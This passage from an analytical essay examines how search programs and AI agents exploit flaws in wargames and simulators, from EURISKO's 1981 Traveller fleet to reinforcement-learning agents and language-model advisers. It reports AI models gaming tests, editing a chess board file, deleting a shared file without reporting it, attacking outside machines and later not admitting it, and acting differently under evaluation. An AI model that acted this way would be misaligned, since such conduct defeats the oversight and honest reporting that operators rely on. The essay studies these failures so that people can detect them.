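Tables of how fast an army advances show how numbers can multiply without new evidence. According to a history that GAO reprinted, two officers, Hulse and Parsons, studied 52 successful attacks from the Second World War and in 1954 published rough ranges of speed for battalions and somewhat larger armoured groups. By 1958 an Army handbook had reduced these to 30 ranges, which the Army War College then turned into 720 exact rates, mostly by interpolation. In 1963 another manual wrongly treated the rates as the speeds of whole divisions and converted them to miles per day. Models still used tables descended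 from these in 1969. The 720 rates looked more precise than the original ranges, but they drew on no new battles and no longer showed how widely speeds had varied.

Extra detail can therefore leave the wrong plan ranked first and make people trust it more. Suppose designers add supply to the model and guess that it lowers plan C's score by 0.25 and plan D's by 0.15, when the true reductions are 0.4 and 0.1. C still wins, 0.65 to 0.55, and the sponsor now believes that the model has accounted for supply.

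Uneven detail also changes what players do. Weuve and colleagues, who draw heavily on Perla's textbook, hold that models steer players towards whatever the models handle well and away from what they handle badly. If the port exercise has forty pages of rules on gunnery and one paragraph on supply, players will spend their time on gunnery, and adding ten more pages on gunnery would worsen the imbalance. The guide also warns against reusing a model for a purpose it wasn't built for. A crude model of air combat may be good enough to estimate losses among transport aircraft in a supply game, but not to decide a game about air combat.

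In the 2006 article, Rubel recommends making a game as realistic as possible without adding factors unrelated to its purpose. He considers including too much at least as damaging as leaving out something significant. *Modeling for Campaign Analysis* (Hillestad, Bennett and Moore, 1996) likewise advised the Pentagon to develop a set of models with different capabilities instead of one "supermodel".

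The inequality for plans C and D suggests where to add detail first. The designers need to know only whether supply would lower C's value by over 0.2 more than D's, not its exact effect on either plan. An experienced supply officer may be able to answer that without a new model. If the officer can't, measuring the difference is probably more useful than programming it. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes RAND analyst John Stockfisch, who called in 1975 for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work, including operational tests. For the port exercise, that could mean driving a company of tanks as far inland as plan C requires and recording how much fuel they use.

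## Programs that search rules and simulators for winning plans

A program that simulates the same battle thousands of times is much more likely than a human player to find an omission in a wargame that lets it win, because it tries more combinations of rules. The best-known case is EURISKO, a program that won a fleet-design tournament in 1981 and another, under changed rules, in 1982.

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote EURISKO to see whether a program could discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, as well as use the ones people gave it. He tried it on eight subjects, including fleet design, set theory and computer chip design.

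### A trillion credits to spend

Trillion Credit Squadron is a wargame based on Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of starships and then fights other players' fleets. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), reports that the rules ran to about 200 pages and that battle tactics were mostly trivial, so the design of the fleets decided who won. A ship had about 50 adjustable features with roughly ten values each, which allows about 10^50 different designs, and a fleet could include up to 100 of them. The game's publishers had concluded from their own mathematical model that the best fleet was about 20 giant ships.

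Lenat entered the game's rules by hand as 146 concepts, such as armour and missiles, and supplied a starting fleet close to the publishers' favourite. EURISKO then repeatedly altered the fleet, discarded any version that broke the game's rules and simulated a battle between two versions. After each battle, it compared the winner with the loser and proposed several general rules that would have picked the winner, such as "more armour is better". It tested these against its records of earlier battles. If more than one passed, it built new fleets that each followed one general rule and violated the others, and simulated more battles. The general rules that passed these tests guided the next alterations.

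The first alterations were random, but patterns soon appeared. More ships did better than fewer, small ships better than large ones, and many small missiles better than giant guns. EURISKO also derived a general heuristic that the best choice is usually near an extreme but not at it, and its final fleet had 96 ships when the rules allowed 100.

EURISKO sometimes got a good rule from a bad explanation. Energy guns kept losing because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. But the heuristic EURISKO drew from these defeats was about the guns' inability to hit at long range. Lenat still thought it was a good heuristic, but anyone who used it to explain the defeats would have been wrong.

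### The fleet of 96 ships

*Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post, lists the full 1981 fleet. Seventy-five of the 96 ships were slow, heavily armoured 11,100-ton vessels of one class, built from hollowed-out asteroids, a cheap kind of hull under the rules. The rest included a few small ships so agile that almost nothing could hit them, and a few with one huge, easily aimed weapon for destroying such ships if an enemy had any.

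EURISKO found the small ship by accident. In one simulated battle, a lifeboat was the only survivor of a fleet, and the enemy fired at it round after round without hitting it. EURISKO turned this into a rule to include such a ship in every fleet.

Most of the other players brought about 20 giants. Lenat gives these approximate numbers for the most common course of a battle:

| Exchanges of fire | EURISKO's ships left | Enemy ships left |
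|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

A fifth exchange finished off the enemy, although Lenat had never played the game before. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and later ones resigned in the first or second round of combat. The opponent in the final had a fleet much like EURISKO's, but without the small, agile ships. Lenat pointed out that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave only its unhittable ship in the line, withdraw the others for repairs and effectively restart the battle as often as necessary. The opponent surrendered after working through the calculations.

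The organisers then changed the rules to remove the features EURISKO had used, for example by banning repairs during battle. Lenat ran the program on the new rules, and it produced nearly the opposite fleet. Most of the ships were very fast and had no armour. They still had no large guns, although the new rules made those much cheaper. This fleet won in 1982. *Note to Self*, which couldn't find a list of its ships, reports that the organisers asked Lenat not to take part in 1983.

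Lenat wrote that the first win made EURISKO the ranking player in the United States. *Note to Self* says there were three separate tournaments in 1981 and no play-off between the winners, though it judges that the other two winning fleets were conventional and would have lost to EURISKO's.

### How much of the win was Lenat's

Lenat ran EURISKO overnight and reviewed the results each morning, deleting heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable and rewarding the ones he understood and liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and the program with 40. He said that neither could have won alone, and that all the innovative designs came from EURISKO.

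A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion, thinks crediting EURISKO with even 40 per cent of the win is probably too generous, since Lenat was promoting the program. In the commenter's view, Lenat won the tournament and used EURISKO as a tool for tedious calculations.

A person certainly could not have done the calculations by hand. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports about 10,000 simulated battles. Most tournament battles took two to four hours to play, so playing 10,000 would take one person at least ten years of full-time work. But this shows only the value of fast simulation. Random changes, a simulator and Lenat's morning review might have produced the same fleet without EURISKO's machinery for discovering heuristics.

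EURISKO may not deserve credit for the main idea, because the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, though less extreme, fleet, and neither Lenat nor the blog mentions a program behind it. Apparently, a careful reader of the rules could see that many armoured ships would beat a few huge ones. EURISKO's contribution may have been to push the idea further and add the specialist ships.

To help settle this, someone could rerun the search once with Lenat's kind of review, once without it and once with random changes alone. For decades outsiders could not try, because Lenat never released the code and said he had kept no copy. According to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, hobbyists found it in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death made his files accessible. Another enthusiast soon had EURISKO running with almost no changes. The archive also holds files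 about Traveller, which still needed sorting out. The people working on them promised to release them later, according to *Eurisko lives*, a post on a Traveller forum.

These enthusiasts have revived the program, but reproducing its fleets is a separate task. A fair attempt would also need the exact tournament rules, and Pete, a member of the same forum, found that accounts differ on whether the organisers used special rules.

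### An exploit without a war to compare it with

Lenat called EURISKO's discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" and thought few of them would apply to real naval design. But no one can confirm that they exploit the rules, because that would require correcting the game to match reality, and there are no real starships to compare it with.

Some of the tricks can be recognized as exploits even without a real war to compare them with. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit killed one person and left the ship fully manned. Even in an imagined future, it makes no sense for one hit to kill 270 people on one ship and a single person on another. The game's designers presumably wanted such a hit to weaken the ship.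 If they had made it kill a fifth of the crew, 101 would have fallen to 81 and the trick would not have worked.

The asteroid hulls are harder to judge. A hollow rock may really have been the cheapest warship in that imaginary economy, and the players with elegant cruisers may have misunderstood it. If so, the design is a discovery about the fictional world, much as Move 37 was a discovery about Go.

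The fleet also benefited from gaps in the rules that would matter in any war. According to the blog, its nuclear missile batteries never ran out of ammunition. If they had run out after two exchanges, 70 ships with few other weapons would have faced 11 surviving giant ships. The tournament also fully restored the winner's fleet after every battle, so it placed no value on how many ships survived. EURISKO's fleet typically lost at least 50 of its 96 ships and still began the next battle at full strength, whereas a real admiral would have had at most 46 left.

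The 1982 rules were a rough test of how much the first fleet depended on particular rules. Lenat says they nullified most of its unusual features, as one would expect if those features were exploits. The test was rough because the organisers changed several rules at once and were trying to stop one kind of fleet, not to make the game more realistic. Most of EURISKO's general heuristics about the game remained valid, including the one about stopping just short of an extreme. That heuristic probably works well under any rules with many thresholds, for the same reason that the thirtieth strength point is worth so much in a combat table that rounds down.

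Experienced players jeered at both fleets. Lenat thought most of these players were applying rules of thumb from real life, which led them to the kinds of fleet the publishers expected. EURISKO had no common sense, so it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. This helped it win the tournament, but it would be a serious defect in an adviser to a real navy.

### Tanks on impassable ground

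Army researchers have since met the same problem in simulations of real terrain. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an "artificial commander" for a brigade-sized attack called TigerClaw. The Blue force has to cross a desert valley (a wadi) with only a few crossing points, destroy the Red force and take certain places on the other side.

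The team built the scenario twice. One version used StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game whose units they altered to behave roughly like tanks, infantry and artillery. The other used OpSim, a simulator for military planning. The agents received these rewards:

| Event | StarCraft II | OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| Red unit destroyed | +10 | +1 |
| Blue unit destroyed | −10 | −1 |
| Unit damaged | none | +0.5 for Red, −0.5 for Blue |
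| Movement | +10 for crossing the wadi, −10 for retreating | −0.01 per km from the goal at every step |

In early experiments, an agent discovered that a fault in the simulator let armoured units cross terrain that was supposed to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues mention this in one sentence, without saying which simulator had the fault or how they repaired it. If the terrain was the wadi, the agent had avoided the scenario's main problem, which was choosing where to cross, and in the StarCraft version it would also have earned 10 points for crossing it.

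The fault was in the environment, since Blue was supposed to get across. Any change to the reward that fixed the problem would also have discouraged legitimate crossings, so the simulator itself had to stop the tanks from crossing illegitimately.

The team also worried that their agents sacrificed units whenever this raised the final reward, which a human commander might not accept. They tried penalising losses, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. An example with invented results shows why. Suppose a reckless attack crosses the wadi, destroys six Red units and loses five Blue ones, while a careful attack crosses, destroys three and loses one. If Blue gains 10 points for crossing and 10 for each Red unit destroyed, and loses x points for each of its own units lost, the attacks score 70 − 5x and 40 − x. The careful attack scores higher only when x is above 7.5, so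 a penalty of 5 would be too small here, but the team's penalty of 10 would be enough. Once x is above 40, even the careful attack scores less than not attacking.

The OpSim rewards similarly trade off lives against time. At 10 km from the goal, waiting ten steps reduces the reward as much as a destroyed unit does. A commander who needed a long pause to bring up artillery would receive a much lower reward.

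The trained OpSim agent nevertheless lost an average of only 0.4 units over 100 test battles and destroyed 8.4 Red units. A program that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The agent fought only with its tanks and fighting infantry and kept vulnerable units out of contact. These may be sound tactics, but the agent was trained and tested in the same simulator, so the result doesn't show whether it was skilled at fighting or only at OpSim. In one StarCraft set-up, Red also followed the same script in every battle, which would let an agent learn where the enemy would be.

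Goecks and colleagues warn that researchers often miss such exploits during training and discover them only when they carefully inspect the finished agent's behavior. They also see a benefit, since the exploits show designers which flaws in the simulator to repair.

### Shields that grow back

Two cases from another StarCraft project, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, show how differently the faults can arise. The challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of one army. Dharna and colleagues collected accounts of both cases from researchers who built the challenge.

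In the first case, the designers rewarded the agents for damage to the enemy's health or shields. The agents learned to delay killing units of the Protoss race, whose shields grow back over time, so that they could damage the shields again. If a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it at once earns a reward for 150 points of damage, but letting the shields recover fully four times and destroying them again each time raises the total to 350.

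Regenerating shields are a normal part of StarCraft, and the agents used them as intended. The flaw was in the score, which counted damage when the designers wanted victories. A military exercise could have the same flaw if it awarded points for enemy losses while Red received replacements every night. Blue would then score more by wearing down one Red battalion for ten days than by destroying it on the first.

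In the second case, the researchers had removed these intermediate rewards. The agents' results improved, and the team thought they were learning to fight, but they had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over the army and was good enough to win. The score was reasonable, but a gap in the environment let the built-in player win for the agents. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

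Umpires who fill in the decisions missing from a plan can give it the same kind of undeserved credit.

Such stories don't establish how often agents exploit their simulators. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, and the number of projects they were drawn from is unknown. Researchers rarely tell stories about agents that learn ordinary strategies, and they can't report exploits they never noticed. The same selection affects EURISKO, since a program that lost in the first round of a fleet tournament would probably have left no record. The cases do establish that search can find loopholes in combat games and that rising scores can hide them. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to inspect every agent in a defined group and also report those that found no exploit.

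### Language models that start from the rulebook

EURISKO and the StarCraft agents found their tricks by fighting many battles. A language model can instead read the rules and try to reason out a strategy before its first move. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) tested this with 15 models in 54 matches of a purpose-built wargame. The models kept no memory from one match to the next, so they couldn't improve by trial and error as EURISKO did.

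Two models face each other on a small map, and each tries to destroy the other's base. Most of the enemy's side is hidden until a player scouts it. A player can send tanks or build a nuclear weapon. Under the later rules, two tank hits destroy a base. The nuclear weapon requires a missile silo, 25 units of uranium and knowledge of where the enemy base is. Players can also send messages and propose ceasefires, peace or surrender.

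The models converged on nuclear weapons as the way to win. Of the 36 matches played under broadly the same rules, 28 ended in a nuclear victory, 4 in conquest by tanks, 3 in a surrender and 1 in peace. Across all 54 matches, every nuclear launch came between turns 16 and 23. Nuclear wins took an average of 18.9 turns, compared with 12.3 for the four tank conquests.

Ricci infers that the models attempted conquest too rarely, and that conquest takes more skill but isn't inherently worse. The figures don't establish this, because they cover only successful conquests and would have to include failed attacks too. If most players who committed their tanks to an early attack lost them and then lost the race for the bomb, avoiding the attack was good judgement.

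Besides the rules, the instructions named both ways of winning and gave tactical advice to scout early with a drone and push tanks into enemy territory. The models' preference for the bomb is more striking because they chose it despite the hint to attack with tanks. But they were hardly exploiting a loophole, since the instructions listed building the bomb as a path to victory.

The ceasefire rule is closer to a loophole. A ceasefire stops ordinary attacks for three turns but still allows a nuclear launch, at an extra cost of 6 uranium. A player who is close to having the bomb could propose a truce, finish the silo in safety and then fire. The models proposed 46 ceasefires, and their opponents refused 43 of them. That is consistent with the opponents seeing the danger, though they may just have wanted to keep attacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* planted known loopholes in games, so it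 is better suited to testing whether a model recognises one.

Many of the models also had trouble keeping track of the game. The engine rejected 5.6 per cent of their actions as illegal, and about 58 per cent of those rejections came from mistakes about hidden or changed parts of the board, such as giving orders to a unit that no longer existed. These were errors rather than attempts to cheat, and each one wasted an action.

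The nuclear rush may still depend on a gap between the game and a real conflict. A launch is secret until the bomb lands at the end of the turn, and a destroyed base ends the match. The loser can therefore strike back only by happening to launch on the same turn, which never occurred in 46 nuclear wins, even though some losers had silos. Ricci could test how much the strategy depends on this rule by letting a side with a working silo and enough uranium fire once after its base falls, and rerunning the matches.

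## How an AI adviser scored by exercises could learn to win the exercise

EURISKO compared thousands of fleets and kept the ones that won. An AI adviser that picks plans by their exercise results does much the same, and the plan with the highest score tends to be one that works better in the game than it would in a war. This happens even if no person or machine is looking for a loophole.

### Why the highest score is partly error

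Write a plan's score as

S = V + E,

where V is the plan's real value in a war and E is the game's error. E is positive when the game flatters the plan, perhaps because the beach rule speeds up its landing or because the dice fell well.

Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best of 100 plans scores about 3.5. Because V and E vary equally, each accounts for half of that score on average. The winning plan therefore has a true value of about 1.8, whereas selecting directly on V would have found a plan with a value of about 2.5.

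Errors of this kind make a search less efficient but don't make it harmful. The best of 10,000 plans scores about 5.4 and is worth 2.7, so a longer search still finds better plans. Replaying every plan many times also averages out the effect of the dice, but not the effect of the beach rule, which helps the same plan every time.

Loopholes are worse. Suppose one plan in 1,000 uses a loophole that gives it a score of 10, although its real value is −2, lower than about 98 per cent of ordinary plans. An ordinary plan has practically no chance of scoring 10, so a loophole plan wins whenever the search finds one. The probability that a search of N plans finds at least one is 1 − 0.999^N.

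| Plans compared | Chance of meeting a loophole | Winner's average score | Winner's average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | −2.0 |

The score rises in every row, while the real value rises at first and then collapses. Developers who see only the scores would conclude that their adviser keeps improving.

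These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how common loopholes are in a typical wargame. The table also assumes the search draws plans at random. A program that keeps altering its best plans, as EURISKO did, may reach a loophole that random draws would almost never hit, if the steps towards it also raise the score.

### Four routes from scores to advice

Developers can use exercise scores to train an adviser, to choose between advisers, to revise an adviser's prompts or memory after each game, or to guide its search through simulated games before it answers.

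Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, describe a research prototype they trained to show Blue's planners how Red might attack, for a project of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In one scenario, Red's aircraft have to destroy Blue's armoured units before those units capture two bridges. The agent, playing Red, received a point for each Blue unit destroyed, another for destroying all the armour, and a small continuous penalty that encouraged it to act quickly. After 17,587 practice battles it won 91 per cent of its test battles, compared with 27 per cent for a plan written by a person.

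The simulator leaves out fuel, fatigue, morale and maintenance. When the team replayed the battles, they saw Red's aircraft wait at the edge of Blue's missile range until all the planes assigned to attack the air defences could strike together. Massing for such an attack is sensible, but in this simulator the waiting burned no fuel. The win rate doesn't show how much of the agent's lead depended on that, but replaying the same plan with fuel added would help to measure it.

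Chance and colleagues acknowledge that a real Red commander might not accept the agent's risks, but they think Blue should prepare for the attack anyway. That is reasonable if the attack is reckless but possible, whereas if the aircraft would run out of fuel, Blue will have moved its defences to stop an attack that could not happen.

Their other scenario, a coastal defence, shows how hard it is to write a score. Each attack earned 5 points, and winning earned a bonus that shrank by 1 point per time step to encourage quick victories. A unit that delayed victory by one step to attack again would therefore gain 5 points and lose 1. Limited ammunition would restrain this, and the team doesn't report any unit doing it.

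Developers can also leave the models as they are and choose among them. A defence ministry that ran 20 models through the port exercise and bought the winner would be selecting partly for error in the scores, even if none of the models had seen the game before.

*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) automates this choice within a game. Black and Darken, of the Naval Postgraduate School, hope eventually to build a superhuman agent that could advise military planners. Their agent contains several behaviour models, some scripted and some trained. At every decision, it predicts the final score each model would achieve and follows the one with the highest prediction. It performed 62.6 per cent better than the best single model. Adding models helped even when the new ones played worse overall, apparently because each was good in a few situations.

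Black and Darken see an advantage in being able to add models "without concern for model balance or validation". This is also a risk, because a poor model that has learned one loophole will take over exactly when the loophole raises the score. Choosing the highest prediction also favours predictions that are too high, which adds to the error from the game itself. Scores in their game depend on kills, losses and control of urban areas, and its combat model is deliberately simple. In a companion paper, Black and Darken (2024) concede that winning games is just the first step towards showing that an AI system can give planners useful insight.

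An AI adviser can learn to win the exercise through saved notes and prompts, without training or a choice between models. After an exercise, the staff might save a note saying that their side won by landing the whole force on the beach, or keep the prompt that produced the winning plan. The adviser reads the note before the next exercise and recommends the same landing.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured a similar effect in AI agents that shared a record of their work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. The habit carried over when agents were given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The tasks were not wargames but problems with automated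 checks, and an agent might reasonably take "accepted" to mean that the shortcut is allowed. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. Staff who discover that a winning plan relied on the beach rule should therefore probably delete the plan from the adviser's memory, because adding a warning may not be enough.

An adviser that searches before it answers can find loopholes without having learned anything from earlier exercises. When asked for a plan, it generates 10,000, runs each through a simulator and recommends the one with the best result. If loopholes are as common as in the table, the recommended plan will almost always rely on one.

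Repairing the beach rule affects each route differently. The searching adviser stops using the beach at once, because its next search no longer finds an advantage there. A trained adviser may keep landing there until its developers retrain it. A saved note stays in memory until someone deletes it, and a model chosen for a contract under the old rule keeps the contract.

None of the four routes requires intent to deceive. The adviser can honestly report that its plan scored best. But training could teach it to deceive if reviewers penalized the exploits they noticed, because it would then score best by using exploits they missed. Leaving the beach out of its explanation would help keep such an exploit unnoticed.

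### Planning tools and what their makers score

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American military programmes that use, or probably use, language models to support decisions. Thunderforge, awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft operations plans and wargame courses of action automatically. Its trials are with the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense Llama, Scale AI's military version of a Meta model, also generates courses of action. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts for work that includes planning.

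Drinkall lists what each programme does but not how its developers measure success. Thunderforge could be an example of the searching adviser because it runs wargames automatically, but that depends on how it uses the results. A tool that shows planners where each course of action fails is much less risky than one that ranks the courses of action by wins.

Scale AI's policy paper *Agentic Warfare* describes AI-enabled wargaming as a very small part of American wargaming, with promising pilots but too little evidence comparing them. The company wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without the tools, on measures such as planning speed, the quality of courses of action, and how well staffs identify risks. The comparison is a good idea, though Scale AI sells such tools and so has an interest in wider trials. Much depends on who judges the quality of a plan. If the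 judges only count wins in the same game, a staff whose software found the beach rule will appear to plan better.

China has similar projects. Black and Darken's companion paper describes AlphaWar, a wargaming system inspired by DeepMind's StarCraft program, and Mozi, which the Chinese military uses in training and education. Mozi's makers also designed it for training AI agents. It imitates a commercial game that Americans use, from the same series as the simulator in the British coastal scenario. If Mozi also copied that game's omissions, advisers on opposing sides could learn some of the same exploits.

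Developers could score an adviser on more than whether it wins. Drinkall ran 90 crisis simulations with three models that are now old and measured how often they struck civilian targets and how many civilian casualties they were prepared to cause. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, a difference that a count of victories would miss. Drinkall didn't score the models against correct answers, because strategic decisions rarely have a single right one. The lack of right answers is also part of why exercise results attract developers, since wins are easy to count.

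There is no publicly documented case of an AI adviser's rule exploit reaching a real military decision. The British prototype and Black and Darken's agents are research projects, and the American programmes are recent. Because of military secrecy, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be in medicine or aviation, and a commander who followed such a plan might never learn why it had looked good. Still, concern about AI advisers currently rests on the selection argument and on what agents have done in simulators.

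### How often current models exploit tests

There is much better evidence about AI models exploiting other kinds of tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

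As an example of cheating, Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free some space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The wargame player who defeats Orange by starting a war with Red makes the same kind of mistake, since both reach the stated goal by destroying something the instructions didn't mention.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked cheated in tests that involved breaking into simulated computer systems within set limits. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the test. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong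 less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive anyone. Such cheating may also become harder to catch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that let monitors oversee AI systems are weakening.

The American standards agency NIST describes a form of test cheating closer to a wargame exploit. An agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the setting the test is supposed to imitate. The NAVTAG officer did the same when he inferred from the length of a turn that missiles were coming.

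None of these rates measures strategic advice. The tests mostly look for actions that cross a boundary, such as tampering with a scorer or attacking the wrong machine. Landing on the beach is a legal order, so a monitor that looks for tampering would not flag it. GPT-6.2 Astra could recommend that landing in every exercise and keep its rate of 0.8 per cent. The highest rates could also overstate the danger from an adviser that can only submit a written plan, because it has no scoring files to edit.

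A chess experiment by the research group Palisade shows how much this access matters. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how the group told OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, to beat a chess program far too strong for it. o3 never won by normal play, but in 88 per cent of runs it hacked the game's environment, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An umpire who moved the pieces by hand would have prevented this, but would still carry out the landing for a player who exploited the beach rule.

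Models also increasingly show signs of recognising that they may be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked awareness of being tested to something the model did in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying how, or how much, that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Every player of a wargame knows it is a game, so for an adviser only the change in behaviour matters.

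A model can also mistake reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The incident concerned computer security, but an adviser with the same habit could take a real crisis for an exercise and recommend whatever usually scores well.

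### Whether knowledge, officers or a shortage of exercises would prevent it

Unlike EURISKO, a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about real wars, including the fact that tanks need fuel, so it might reject the beach landing without being told to. The invented figures give an idea of how much this should help. If the model screens out nine loopholes in ten, one plan in 10,000 still uses a loophole it has missed. The chance that a search of 100 plans includes at least one such plan falls from 9.5 per cent to 1 per cent, but in a search of 10,000 plans it is still 63 per cent. Better knowledge makes a larger search safe, up to a point, but developers with cheap computing may search more.

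The model's knowledge also has to affect its plans. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. A planning model could likewise explain the fuel problem correctly when asked and still submit a plan that ignores it, especially after training that rewarded such plans. Agents that learn only from a simulator, like the British one, have no outside knowledge to draw on, while language models have probably been trained on rulebooks and players' guides as well as military history.

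Military staffs would also review the advice, and Thunderforge's design includes human oversight. Experienced officers would surely catch some exploits. The British team noticed that its agent was taking unusual risks by replaying battles and mapping where its aircraft flew, so good tools for inspecting a plan help.

A long search makes their job harder, however. Among 10,000 plans, about ten on average would exploit a loophole, and all of them would outscore the best ordinary plan. An officer who rejected the top plan would therefore be offered another loophole next. If the officer had an 80 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance of catching all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. In practice several would probably use the same gap, which would make them much easier to screen than plans that used different gaps, because an officer who had spotted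 the beach rule once would recognize it again.

Officers are also likely to miss an exploit that fits what they learned from earlier games or makes their own plans look better. Scale AI itself warns against trusting these tools prematurely and against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

Armed forces hold too few large games with human players to train an AI adviser, but the British agent didn't need any. It finished its 17,587 battles, and the tests that followed, in about 16 hours on one rented virtual machine. AI referees could make games that depend on an umpire's judgment almost as easy to repeat. An adviser that searches a simulator can also use it to develop a plan that no exercise has covered.

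A shortage of exercises can make choosing between models less reliable. Suppose 20 equally good models each play five exercises, with an even chance of winning each one. The chance that at least one model wins all five is 1 − (31/32)^20, or 47 per cent, and a ministry that bought that model would be getting one no better than the others.

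## What robotics learned about behaviour tuned in simulation

A ministry that picks an adviser by its exercise scores may never find out whether it chose well. Robotics researchers usually find out within minutes. They train a walking robot in a simulator, where falls do no damage and a computer can run thousands of attempts at once, and then put the robot on a real floor. Often it walks worse there. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. For a policy π it is

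gap(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π),

where J is the average score, such as the distance walked in a minute.

Part of the gap between simulated and real performance is ordinary inaccuracy. If the simulated floor is slightly too grippy, almost every gait does a little worse in reality. Exploitation is different because training favours whatever scores highest, including behaviour whose performance the simulator greatly overestimates. Suppose a handwritten gait covers 10 metres in the simulator and 9 on a real floor, while a trained gait covers 30 in the simulator and 4 on the floor. The simulator has the same errors in both cases, but it overestimates the first gait by 1 metre and the second by 26. An engineer who checked the simulator only with the handwritten gait would think it accurate to within about 10 per cent.

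### Surfing on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and the hiders had the first 40 per cent of each game to prepare. At each time step the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse, and neither team earned points for touching a box.

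After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of locked boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter, although the researchers had expected the contest to end once the ramps were locked.

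This was possible because the simulator let an agent move by applying a force to itself, even when it wasn't touching the ground. An agent could also grab an object, which bound the two together. So an agent on top of a box could grab the box, push itself forward and take the box along. A person standing on a real box couldn't do this, because they would have nothing to push against except the box.

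Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiders found their own exploit, pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that the seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

The hiders responded to box surfing by trying to lock every box before building their shelter, a sensible defence against an attack that couldn't happen in reality. In the port exercise, Red could similarly learn to keep a large garrison behind a beach where no real force could land so quickly. An analyst who looked for exploits only in Blue's winning plan would miss this distortion in Red's plan.

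### Monsters that never fired

People wrote the hide-and-seek simulator, but Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used one that a neural network had learned from recordings. In their scenario, from the computer game *Doom*, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

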